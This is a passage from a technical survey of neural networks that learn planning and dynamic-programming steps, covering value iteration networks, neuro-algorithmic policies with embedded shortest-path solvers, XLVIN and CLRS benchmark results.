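| 64 × 64 | 4.0% | 53.2% | 100% |

VProp, an intermediate version, has propagation factors but also a learned cost for leaving a square, which can still act as a wall. Its success on the largest maps varied widely from run to run. The VIN's poor results are only partly due to map size, since it was already well below Tamar and colleagues' 82.5% on 16-by-16 maps. Nardelli and colleagues' best VIN runs were consistent with that figure, but the average run was worse, so unreliable training also contributed.

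### Is the exact recurrence needed?

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) found the same unreliability when the training data included correct moves. A VIN's accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data and depended on the random starting weights. They described the VIN as an ordinary recurrent network, one that applies the same layer repeatedly to its own output, with an unusual maximum operation in the middle. They replaced the weighted sum and maximum with a long short-term memory (LSTM) update, a standard recurrent layer in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. The resulting network, GPPN, still updates a grid repeatedly but no longer uses the value iteration update.

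On 15-by-15 mazes with moves in four directions, GPPN found a shortest path from 99.2% of starting squares, and the VIN from 93.9%. The gap was widest with 10,000 training mazes (97.8% against 90.3%) and narrowest with 100,000 (99.9% against 97.3%), the opposite of what we would expect if building in the recurrence saved data. Lee and colleagues concluded that a good planning network does not need the VIN's structure, though they allowed that the structure might have benefits hidden by the difficulty of training a VIN. They tested only on mazes of the same size as the training mazes.

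In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained VINs on only 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes of winding tunnels, at sizes up to 32 by 32. The VINs did not generalise to the ten unseen test mazes. Yang and colleagues attributed this mainly to the shortage of data, since Tamar and colleagues had used 5,000 maps.

Yang and colleagues' own method did generalise from such small sets. They trained a convolutional network to predict each stage of breadth-first search from the one before, and at test time they ran it repeatedly on its own output. Breadth-first search is an exact algorithm that explores outward from the start, one ring of squares at a time, and then traces the route back from the goal. This is a learned step with hints. They report that it reached 100% accuracy on unseen mazes, while a network trained only on the final moves failed completely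 on the larger mazes. A VIN is also trained only on the final moves, so it gets no examples of the intermediate values it has to compute. A planning loop therefore needs less data than an ordinary network, but on this evidence a few dozen mazes are not enough unless the training data also include the intermediate steps.

### Why extra iterations broke training

Long paths need many iterations, but there are ways to make each iteration carry information farther. Tamar and colleagues ran a first loop on a map at half resolution and passed its values to a second loop at full resolution. On 28-by-28 maps, this cut K from 36 to 16 and raised success from 97.0% to 98.1%. A larger window also helps information travel farther, but Lee and colleagues found that a VIN's accuracy generally fell with windows wider than 5 squares. With either method, a path ten times longer still needs about ten times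 as many iterations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, therefore tried simply adding iterations. Each iteration is one layer of the network, so they call the number of iterations depth. The table gives success rates on 25-by-25 mazes, sorted by the length of the shortest path. Their agent could move forward or turn 90 degrees, and a turn counted as a step. The window was 5 squares wide, so information about the goal travelled two squares per layer. This helps explain how 30 layers could solve some paths of more than 60 steps.

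| Network | Layers | 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN | 90 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 60 | 99.1% | 28.9% | 1.3% |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.02% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

With 90 layers, the plain VIN failed even on short paths that it had solved with 30. Extra iterations of correct value iteration do no harm, so the problem is in training. The error signal passes back through every layer, and each layer multiplies it by the same weights. If each layer shrinks the signal by a tenth, 100 layers reduce it to about 0.003% of its original strength, and training stalls. If each layer enlarges it by a tenth, 100 layers multiply it by almost 14,000, and training becomes unstable.

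Wang and colleagues suspected the maximum operation as well, because it sends the error through only one action at each square. They measured the variety of winning actions across the layers of a VIN and found that it fell to zero at the greatest depths. This is weaker evidence than the success rates, because the loss of variety could be a result of failed training rather than its cause.

Their repair groups the layers into blocks that each start with an ordinary value iteration layer. During training, the remaining layers update each square using a randomly chosen action instead of the best one, which spreads the error signal over more of the network. A bad random choice could lower the values, so the block keeps the larger of each result and the value from its first layer. It outputs a weighted average of all its layers, which gives the error signal a short route back. At test time, every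 layer uses the best action, so the block computes ordinary value iteration steps with some averaging.

The repaired network, Highway VIN, reached the goal on 90.1% of the longest paths with 300 layers, but took the shortest possible route in only 81.1% of cases. A version with shortcuts for the error signal but without the other two changes peaked at 17.5% on the longest paths and collapsed at 180 layers.

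The GPPN results also weaken Lee and colleagues' conclusion. GPPN trained without trouble at 300 layers and did well on short paths, but extra layers never helped it with long ones. Averages over all starting squares had hidden this because most squares in these mazes are fairly close to the goal. The structure of value iteration seems to matter, but only when the path is long and the network trains properly.

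### Five thousand layers

Wang, Wu and colleagues addressed both the walls and the depth in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024). Their network, DT-VIN, calculates a separate set of window weights for every square from the 3-by-3 patch of map around it, so it can represent a wall as a move that fails. The rule that produces the weights has only 324 learned numbers. Lee and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2018.

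DT-VIN also passes each set of window weights through a softmax. Because the weights then sum to one, backpropagation divides each square's error signal among its neighbours without changing the total, as in the second pass of the smoothed recurrence. Without the softmax, the gradients exploded and the network failed every task.

The remaining change is to the loss. If the shortest path has l steps, layer l is the earliest that could have the right answer, and every later layer should have it too. During training, Wang and colleagues therefore applied the loss directly to every tenth layer from l onward. In a 600-layer network, for a path of 95 steps, they would apply it at layers 100, 110 and so on up to 600. When they applied it to all layers regardless of path length, the network did worse than with no extra error signals, presumably because the early layers were trained to produce an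 answer before information about the goal could reach them.

Each network was trained and tested at a single maze size, and the best depth was kept for each method. The agent in these mazes could move in four directions and had no turning actions, so the path lengths are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Network | 35 × 35, 1–100 steps | 35 × 35, 200–300 steps | 100 × 100, 1–600 steps | 100 × 100, 600–1,200 steps | 100 × 100, 1,200–1,800 steps |
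|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.4% | 0% | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 95.7% | 0% | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 90.7% | 54.4% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 100% | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

On the largest mazes, DT-VIN did best with 5,000 layers and the other methods with 600. Since 600 layers are too few for the longest paths, the zeros in the last column are expected. GPPN could not go deeper because it ran out of memory. The results for paths of 200 to 300 steps are a fairer comparison, since 600 layers are more than enough for them.

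Too few iterations cannot explain DT-VIN's drop to 88.7% on the longest paths. Part of the reason may be that the training data contained far fewer long paths than short ones. Small errors also add up. If any wrong move ruined the attempt, an 88.7% success rate over 1,500 steps would require fewer than one wrong move in 12,000. Dijkstra's algorithm, the conventional shortest-path method that Wang and colleagues used to calculate the path lengths, makes none.

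A learned planner is easier to justify when the map is missing. Highway VIN and DT-VIN both beat the plain VIN in mazes built with the Doom video game engine, where the input was a set of first-person views. On 15-by-15 mazes, Highway VIN solved 97.0% of paths of 60 to 100 steps, compared with 69.4% for the VIN. But in these experiments a convolutional network first reconstructed the map, and an exact solver could have planned on the same reconstruction, as one does in some game-playing systems.

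Long paths remain an obstacle for newer systems with no planning loop. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tests video-generating models on mazes. At size 8, the models solved 7.5% of mazes when the goal was in the far corner and the path was as long as possible, but 62.2% when the goal was in a random place. Success fell steadily as the path grew longer (a correlation of −0.81), while grid size mattered little for short stretches. The paper suggests splitting a long maze into short segments and generating a video for each in turn.

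### Mazes larger than those in training

MVProp shows that a planning loop trained on small maps can work on larger ones. In a further experiment with moving enemies, Nardelli and colleagues trained it on 8-by-8 maps and used it successfully on 32-by-32 maps. The experiments with deeper VINs don't show whether those networks can do the same, because they were trained and tested on mazes of the same size.

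The largest jumps in maze size from training to testing came from recurrent networks that repeat a block of convolutional layers and have no value recurrence. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes with 20 iterations solved more than 70% of larger ones when given five extra iterations at test time. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), a network trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 30 iterations solved a far larger maze by running for 10,000 iterations, equivalent to about 100,000 convolutional layers.

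This network did not have to be trained at nearly that depth. It receives the original maze again at every iteration, so information about the maze is not lost as the iterations continue. In training, it first runs for a random number of iterations, then learns to reach the solution from the resulting state, with gradients flowing only through the later iterations. It therefore has to learn a step that is useful from many different starting states, and that step can be repeated for as long as a larger maze requires. DT-VIN, by contrast, needed 5,000 layers in training to solve paths of up to 1,800 steps.

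In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) examined what the network had learned. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. But none of the training mazes had loops, and the starting square always had exactly one open neighbour. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on mazes of the training size when they allowed the start to have several neighbours. It also fell steeply when they added loops, and running the network for longer did not help.

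The network's failures on loops are consistent with a simple method called dead-end filling. It closes off any square with only one open neighbour, other than the start and the goal, and repeats until no such squares remain. In a maze of any size without loops, this leaves only the path from start to goal. In a maze with a loop, neither side of the loop is a dead end, so both stay open and the method never compares their lengths. The network's output matched dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. The two differ because the network often fails when the start has several neighbours, and dead-end filling does not.

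Perfect results on larger mazes therefore did not show that the networks had learned to find shortest paths, which value iteration finds with or without loops. When Knutson and colleagues retrained the networks with even a small share of looped mazes, accuracy on looped mazes improved greatly, but accuracy on larger mazes did not.

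## A shortest-path solver inside a game-playing policy

The recurrent maze networks learned a rule that worked on mazes of any size but failed on mazes with loops. A shortest-path program handles loops correctly, so a designer can leave the planning to it and train a network only to supply the costs. Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius (2021) did this for video games in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*. A policy is a rule that picks the player's next action from what is on the screen, and a neuro-algorithmic policy contains an exact solver. The solver is fixed and, unlike a smoothed recurrence, stays exact during training.

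### Planning around moving obstacles

To test the idea, Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius built a game called Crash Jewel Hunt. A fox starts at the left edge of a grid and has to reach a jewel at the right edge. Boxes move down the columns in between, and touching one ends the game. A square that is free now may hold a box three steps later, so their network predicts a cost for every square at every time step up to a planning horizon T.

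The solver plans on a graph with a node for each pair of a square and a time. Edges lead from a square at one time step to the same square or a neighbouring one at the next, so the fox can also wait. Write c(v, t) for the predicted cost of being in square v at time t, and D(v, t) for the cost of the cheapest way to get there. Then

D(v, t) = c(v, t) + the minimum, over v itself and its neighbours u, of D(u, t − 1).

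Every edge runs forward in time, so the graph has no cycles and the recurrence can fill in the table one time step at a time. Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius use Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the same lowest-cost path by always extending the lowest-cost partial path so far. The algorithm requires nonnegative costs, so the network takes the absolute value of its outputs.

The graph is small only because the fox cannot influence the boxes. A 5-by-5 grid with four boxes, each in one of five positions, has 25 × 5⁴ = 15,625 possible game states. The graph represents the boxes only as costs, so a ten-step plan needs 250 nodes. If the fox could push the boxes, the cost of a square would depend on the route taken to it, and the recurrence would no longer be correct.

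Two standard image networks take the last two frames of the game as input, because a single frame does not show which way things are moving. One outputs the costs and the other outputs the start and goal squares. After the solver returns a path, the policy makes the first move and then plans again from the next frames.

The training data are recordings of an expert's games. Part of the training error is the Hamming distance between the solver's path and the expert's, which counts the entries where the two differ. Another part trains the start and goal predictions directly.

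### Running the solver twice

Because the solver is exact, its path has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) provides a way around this. The backward pass shifts the costs by the loss gradient times a step size λ, runs the same solver again, and returns the difference between the two solutions divided by λ. The method works with any solver that minimises a sum of costs, without access to the solver's internal steps.

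Suppose there are two routes, with predicted costs of 2 and 3, and the expert took the second. The solver picks the first, so its output is (1, 0), while the expert's choice is (0, 1). The gradient of the Hamming distance with respect to the solver's output is (1, −1), so using the first route more would increase the mismatch, and using the second more would reduce it.

With λ = 2, the shifted costs are 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 − 2 = 1. The second run picks the second route, and the gradient for the costs is

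((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 2 = (−0.5, 0.5).

Training moves the costs against the gradient, which correctly raises the first route's cost and lowers the second's. With λ = 0.25, however, the shifted costs are 2.25 and 2.75, so the solver picks the first route again. The difference is then (0, 0), and the network learns nothing from the example.

Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues prove that the result is the exact gradient of a different loss function, which interpolates between the flat pieces of the original. In the example, let g be the amount by which the wrong route is cheaper. The original loss is 0 when g is negative and 2 when g is positive. The interpolated loss rises linearly from 0 at g = 0 to 2 at g = 2λ, then stays flat. With λ = 2 the slope extends to g = 4 and includes our gap of 1, but with λ = 0.25 it ends at g = 0.5, so the gap lies on the flat part.

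A larger λ therefore gives a usable gradient over a wider range of costs, but the interpolated loss follows the original less closely. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the shift about the same size as the costs. They used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice hardly mattered. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) describes a method that starts at λ = 0 and adjusts it during training, and reports that the tiny early values gave very sparse gradients and slowed learning. Spitzer and Sanson also conclude that the shift must be on the scale of the predicted costs.

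If λ is very large, the shift outweighs the predicted costs, so with the Hamming distance the second run returns the expert's path whatever the network predicted. The gradient is then the expert's path minus the solver's path, divided by λ. Apart from the division by λ, this is the gradient of the loss from correct paths as its smoothing goes to zero, so the interpolation is mainly useful when the correct paths aren't available.

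Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms*, drop the second run. They pass the incoming gradient back with its sign reversed, which in the example gives (−1, 1), the same direction as before, with no λ to choose. They show that the two methods agree, apart from scale, when the loss gradient points straight at another valid solution. The shortcut can make training unstable because multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves the path unchanged, so nothing keeps the costs from growing or shrinking. Sahoo and colleagues fix this by normalising the costs and adding a little noise to them. With those changes, their method was competitive with more complex ones in several tasks.

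The game policies need a similar safeguard. Once the expert's route has the lowest total cost, even by a tiny amount, the loss is zero and training stops widening the gap. Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius therefore raise the costs on the expert's path slightly during training and lower all the others, so that the network must learn to make the expert's route the lowest-cost one by a margin.

### Learning costs from pictures of terrain

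Before applying the method to games, Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues tested it on the Warcraft task that Berthet and colleagues later used, with maps of four sizes. The table gives the share of maps on which the predicted path had the lowest possible cost. ResNet18 is the same type of image network, trained to output the path directly.

| Map size | With solver, new maps | ResNet18, training maps | ResNet18, new maps |
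|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 96.0% | 100% | 23.0% |
| 18 × 18 | 94.4% | 99.9% | 0.7% |
| 24 × 24 | 94.4% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 94.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% |

The plain network memorised its training maps. The network with the solver had a much easier task because it only had to learn the cost of each kind of terrain. *IGT-OMD* (2026), which still uses the 12-by-12 maps as a benchmark, lists four kinds: grass, forest, water and mountain. Each map size had its own training set, so the table shows that the method works on large maps, but not that a network trained on small maps works on larger ones.

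*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) tested several methods for learning path costs against adversarial attacks on the Warcraft task. All were reasonably robust, and on 24-by-24 maps the two-run method was among the three best for the quality of its chosen paths.

In another experiment, each input was a set of national flags and the label was the shortest round trip through the countries' capitals. The network had to place each flag on a globe, and an exact solver planned the trip. With 40 flags, the combined system found the correct tour for 96.7% of new sets, while ResNet18 never did. The positions the network learned for ten capitals in south-east Asia and Australia closely matched the real ones, although it was trained only on flags and tours. The new sets were drawn from the same 100 flags as the training sets, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar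 flags.

### Results on unseen game levels

Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius used Crash Jewel Hunt and three games from Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels. The player looks for a fixed goal in Maze, crosses lanes of moving obstacles in Leaper, and collects orbs while avoiding enemies in Chaser. They trained on up to 1,000 levels of each game, or 200 for Chaser.

There were three baselines. Behaviour cloning trained an ordinary ResNet18 to copy the expert's moves from the same recordings. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned from rewards over 200 million time steps. DrAC adds altered copies of the images to PPO's training to help it generalise. The reported DrAC results are from the best of its several variants.

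The maze results were the strongest. After training on 100 levels, the neuro-algorithmic policy solved nearly 80% of unseen mazes, which neither PPO nor DrAC managed even with 1,000 levels. With 1,000 levels, it matched PPO trained on 200,000. In the 5-by-5 version of Crash Jewel Hunt, the policy learned from 30 expert games and solved about a third of 1,000 test levels, while behaviour cloning solved fewer than 50.

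In Leaper, however, DrAC did better on the main measure, success rate, though the neuro-algorithmic policy took shorter paths. The policy's paths were also shorter in Maze, even counting only the levels that all the methods solved.

Chaser has no single goal square, and even expert games take about 150 steps, most of them with a risk of dying. For this game, the second network learned to predict an intermediate target, trained on the squares the expert visited between T and 2T steps later, and the solver planned the short-range route to it. This extends the method to games without a fixed goal, but leaves part of the long-range planning to a learned network.

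Planning further ahead improved success in the games with moving obstacles but made no difference in Maze, since nothing moves there. The neuro-algorithmic policy still beat behaviour cloning in Maze, so its benefit does not come only from predicting movement.

How much the solver seems to help depends on the baseline. PPO had to learn good play from rewards, while the neuro-algorithmic policy had expert games to copy, but PPO also saw about 200 million moves, compared with at most 100,000 or so for the policy. Behaviour cloning is a fairer baseline because it used the same recordings, but it still had to learn to plan, whereas the policy had a planner built in. Comparisons between language models and programs have the same mismatch. For most of the games, the expert was itself Dijkstra's algorithm, run on costs that people had labelled using the game's internal state. The policy learned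 to recover good enough costs from the pixels.

### Same generator, same grid

The Procgen training levels came from random seeds 0 to 1,000 and the test levels from seeds 1,000,000 to 1,001,000. For Crash Jewel Hunt, Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius generated 2,000 levels, trained on the first half and tested on the second. The test levels were new, but they came from the same generator as the training levels, with the same rules and similar-looking obstacles. "Combinatorial generalization" in the paper's title means coping with new arrangements of familiar things, and the experiments support that. They did not test unfamiliar graphics or new kinds of obstacle.

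They do not test size generalisation either. Dijkstra's algorithm would work unchanged on a larger grid, but the network around it would not. The part that locates the start and goal ends in a layer with one input and one output for each square, so its trained weights are tied to one grid size. A learned step can generalise to larger grids. *NeuralSolver* (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate an expert in DoorKey, a small grid game, and tested it on larger images than it had seen in training. It performed as well as policies trained at each larger size.

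Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius stress that their method is limited by needing to know the graph in advance. It assumes a grid with five actions, and an action taken on a given square must always lead to the same next square. The published version of Leaper breaks this rule because floating logs carry the player along, so they rewrote the game to move in grid steps and made the player walk with the logs. The obstacles may move at random, in which case the costs become averages, but the player's own moves must have predictable effects. They describe removing any of these assumptions as of "immediate interest" because it would greatly widen the method's use.

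### The one-number objection

Veličković and Blundell object to using a fixed algorithm as a module. A classical algorithm accepts one number per edge, so the network has to reduce everything it has extracted from the image to those numbers. The algorithm treats them as exact, so if they are wrong, or if one number per edge cannot describe the situation, it correctly solves the wrong problem. Veličković and Blundell call this the algorithmic bottleneck, and expect it to do the most harm when there is too little data to estimate the numbers well.

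Their example is a 1955 study of railway capacity by Harris and Ross, an early source of network flow theory. The mathematics needed a single capacity for each stretch of track. Harris and Ross admitted that estimating these capacities was "to a considerable extent, an art", and that they knew of no formula that covered everything that mattered.

The same thing can happen in a game. Suppose a route crosses two squares, and each has a 50% chance of being blocked. If a box always lands on one of them, the route is always blocked. If the squares are always either both blocked or both free, the route is open half the time. Each square has the same cost in both cases, so a solver that adds up costs cannot distinguish them. A vector of many numbers per square could encode the difference.

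The maze results show that the objection doesn't always apply. With only 100 training levels, one cost per square was enough for nearly 80% success. A maze square is either a wall or not, so a single number describes it almost completely. The objection should matter more in environments where one number leaves out more of what matters about each location.

Veličković and Blundell propose replacing the algorithm with a learned network that imitates its steps on vectors. They first train three parts together on artificial problems: an encoder that turns the numbers into vectors, a processor that performs the algorithm's steps on them, and a decoder that turns the result back into numbers. They then freeze the processor and replace the encoder and decoder with new ones, trained to connect it to real inputs and outputs.

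### Planning with vectors in XLVIN

Deac, Veličković and colleagues applied this plan to value iteration in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) and called the result XLVIN. Their processor was a graph neural network. They ran value iteration on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 8 actions, trained the network to predict each iteration's values from the previous ones, and then froze it.

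In a game, an encoder turns the current screen or state into a vector, and a second network predicts how each action changes that vector. The second network learns from observed moves, with a loss that pulls its prediction toward the vector of the state that actually followed and keeps the vectors of different states apart. XLVIN applies this network repeatedly to build a tree of predicted future states, and the frozen processor passes information back up the tree. A final layer chooses an action using the current state's vector from before and after this processing. PPO trains everything except the processor.

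XLVIN therefore doesn't need the graph in advance, which was the main limitation of the neuro-algorithmic policy. But it loses the speed of dynamic programming, because its tree has a separate branch for every sequence of actions, even when two lead to the same state. With five actions, looking ten steps ahead takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, branches, compared with 250 nodes for the ten-step plan on the fox's grid. Deac and colleagues found that performance stopped improving by a depth of four steps in every game they tried, and in two games with 18 actions they looked only one step ahead.

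To test the objection, they compared XLVIN with ATreeC, an earlier planner that builds the same kind of tree but predicts a single reward and value at each node and runs an explicit update on those numbers. The two had the same settings apart from the planning step. They also compared XLVIN with a PPO agent that has no planner. The table shows average scores (higher is better) after very little practice, which is measured in complete plays of the game.

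| Game | Practice plays | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (maximum 200) | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot (minimum −500) | 100 | −500 | −500 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar (minimum −200) | 100 | −200 | −200 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

The CartPole result is clear. In Acrobot and MountainCar, XLVIN was the only method to score above the minimum, but its −185.6 in MountainCar is not far above the minimum there, −200, so Deac and colleagues' word "solving" is generous. Its scores improved to −245.4 in Acrobot and −168.9 in MountainCar when the artificial training problems roughly imitated the dynamics of CartPole, which suggests that the choice of those problems matters.

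They also ran four Atari games for a million moves each. XLVIN was ahead of PPO for most of training, though PPO caught up late in the racing game Enduro. ATreeC trailed XLVIN on all four games in the first half of training, and on Enduro it was worse than PPO. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, since the single numbers are least accurate early in training. The evidence is still indirect, because ATreeC and XLVIN differ in more than the width of what passes between steps. XLVIN's processor had also been trained beforehand on value iteration.

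Deac and colleagues tested the bottleneck more directly on the random problems used to train the processor. They added random noise to the numbers fed into ordinary value iteration and to the vectors fed into XLVIN's processor, then checked how often each chose the best action. Without noise, only value iteration was perfect, but XLVIN soon overtook it as the noise grew. The comparison somewhat favours vectors, because noise of a given strength can partly cancel out across many numbers but not in one. Even so, it illustrates that the exact algorithm is better when its inputs are right but loses more accuracy than the learned step when they are wrong.

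To check whether XLVIN plans, Deac and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the true value of each square in 8 by 8 mazes from XLVIN's vectors. The formula explained about 85% of the variation in the true values before the processor ran, and nearly all of it afterwards. But the processor ran for only four steps, so it could carry information about the goal only four squares. For squares farther away, the encoder must already have supplied a good estimate from the picture of the maze. The processor refined these estimates, but the test doesn't show that it could have found the values without them.

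Using vectors does not guarantee that the bottleneck is gone. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021), a survey that discusses XLVIN, warns that the bottleneck would return if the processor used only a small part of its vector input. This could easily happen because the processor learns from artificial problems whose inputs are a few numbers, and nothing in that training requires it to use the rest of the vector.

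## Graph neural networks that learn the Bellman-Ford step

XLVIN's processor learned to imitate value iteration from examples, and it was good but never perfect on clean inputs. To test whether a network can learn a DP step exactly and then repeat it on problems of any size, researchers often use shortest paths on a graph with given edge lengths. The network has no image to interpret, so it only has to learn the recurrence.

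### One round of Bellman-Ford and one network layer

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. Let dₖ(v) be the length of the shortest route from the source to node v that uses at most k edges, and let w(u, v) be the length of the edge from u to v. Then

dₖ(v) = the minimum, over v itself and its neighbours u, of dₖ₋₁(u) + w(u, v),

with w(v, v) = 0, so that a node can keep the distance it already has. The source starts at 0 and every other node at a number too large to be a real distance. If the scores in the four-node example are lengths and the aim is the shortest route, two rounds are enough:

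| Round | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In round 2, node 4 takes the smaller of 2 + 1 and 1 + 4. As in value iteration, each round extends the search by one step. If no edge has a negative length, a graph of n nodes needs at most n − 1 rounds.

A graph neural network layer has the same outline. If h(v) is the vector at node v, the layer computes

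new h(v) = update(h(v), the pooled value, over v's neighbours u, of message(h(u), w(u, v))).

Training determines "message" and "update", and the designer chooses the pooling, usually a sum, an average, a maximum or a minimum. Suppose h is a single number, each node counts as its own neighbour, "message" adds its two inputs, the pooling takes the minimum, and "update" returns the pooled result unchanged. The layer then performs one round of Bellman-Ford. But the layer's structure doesn't guarantee that training will find those functions.

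### What algorithmic alignment proves

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure this resemblance. A large enough plain network can represent anything a graph neural network can, so they reason that a difference in test accuracy must come from how easily each one learns. If a network with n learned modules would compute the right answer once its modules were replaced with particular functions, its alignment value is n times the number of training examples needed to learn the hardest of those functions. A low value means good alignment.

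When a graph neural network computes shortest paths, each module only has to learn one add-and-compare step. A plain network that receives the whole graph has to learn the entire loop over rounds and nodes, which takes far more training examples. Xu and colleagues analyze a simpler task, summing the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, and their bound on the number of examples is about ℓ² times larger for the plain network than for the graph neural network.

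By their theorem, a network with alignment value M can learn the task from about M examples. The theorem assumes that the modules learn one at a time, in order, each with the correct intermediate answers as its targets. It also assumes that the test problems come from the same distribution as the training problems, with a fixed limit on their size, so it gives no guarantee for larger graphs. The bound is only an upper bound, so a badly aligned network could need fewer examples than it suggests.

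In their experiments, Xu and colleagues trained whole networks in the usual way, without the artificial training procedure, and tuned each until it fitted its training set perfectly. On a DP task, finding the cost of the best route to a monster in a game, only graph neural networks with enough rounds did well on new problems. On subset sum, which asks whether some numbers in a set add up to zero and has no known fast algorithm, graph neural networks failed too.

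*How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, a 2021 follow-up with the same first author, studied inputs outside the training range. According to the summary by Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, it found that extrapolation depends on building the non-linear parts of the task into the architecture or the input features. This is because many networks are built from ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line beyond its training data. It can extend addition correctly because addition is linear, but a minimum has a kink wherever the best option changes. If the network pools with a sum, its learned parts have to approximate those kinks, and the approximation is good only over the training range. Pooling with a minimum leaves only addition to learn.

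This explains why a min-pooling network could extrapolate, but not whether training will find the right addition or how small the error must be for the network to extrapolate.

### Hints and the CLRS benchmark

Most work on learned steps trains the network with hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states. For a shortest-path algorithm, the hints after each round could be every node's current distance and its predecessor, the previous node on its best route so far. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, which uses the encoder, processor and decoder that Veličković and Blundell proposed. After every step, the decoder predicts the algorithm's next state, and the training loss sums the errors in these predictions. At test time the network continues from its own predictions.

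The CLRS benchmark applies this set-up to thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, which is known by its authors' initials, CLRS. Networks train on problems with at most 16 items, such as graph nodes or letters, and are mainly tested on problems with 64.

Early results with hints were discouraging. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) compared three standard processors with and without hints. Hints lowered the average score of all three. For a network that sends messages between every pair of nodes, the average fell from 60.04% to 51.02%, and training without hints was better on 22 of the 30 tasks.

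Mahdavi and colleagues also found that validation scores at the training size poorly predict scores on larger problems. On one graph task, every architecture scored 100% at the training size but between 69% and 88% on larger graphs. Part of the trouble was that the benchmark gave each node a position number scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A network that ran depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed on 16 nodes cut from a 64-node graph, because their position numbers now lay between 0 and 0.25. The random training graphs also lacked variety. On a graph without loops, for instance, breadth-first and depth-first search give every node the same predecessor, so such graphs do not distinguish the two algorithms.

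### Where the scores stand in 2026

The average score over all thirty tasks has risen quickly. Huang and colleagues reached 88.41% by training the encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of the algorithm's state. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached 96.64%. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reached 97.20% with one network for all thirty tasks, trained without hints. Varying the settings by task, with some chosen after seeing results, raised this to 97.98%.

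FloydNet keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) by combining the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for every middle node j. This follows the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, a DP that finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes, except that a softmax average replaces the minimum. The table below gives the scores that Yu and colleagues report for each task that involves DP. Triplet-GMPNN is a standard network from 2022, and G-ForgetNet limits how much hidden information passes from one step to the next.

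| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | G-ForgetNet | FloydNet, no hints | FloydNet, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 97.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 48.5% | 56.3% | 96.2% | 64.2% |
| Longest common subsequence | 80.5% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 95.7% |
| Order for multiplying matrices | 91.7% | 91.1% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Optimal search tree | 73.8% | 83.6% | 74.5% | 82.9% |
| Largest sum of consecutive numbers | 76.4% | 79.0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |

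Shortest paths are close to solved at this size, but the problems that fill in a table of intervals or string positions are not. No score for the optimal search tree has beaten G-ForgetNet's. Hints help FloydNet on the last four tasks and hurt it badly on Floyd-Warshall. Depth confounds this comparison, because predicting hints takes so much memory that the networks with hints had only 8 layers, compared with 32 to 80 for those without. FloydNet averaged 90.13% over the thirty tasks with a fixed training set and 96.64% with an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

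These percentages measure accuracy on single entries, such as one node's predecessor. If errors were independent, a network that got 97% of entries right would get every entry right on only about one in seven 64-node graphs.

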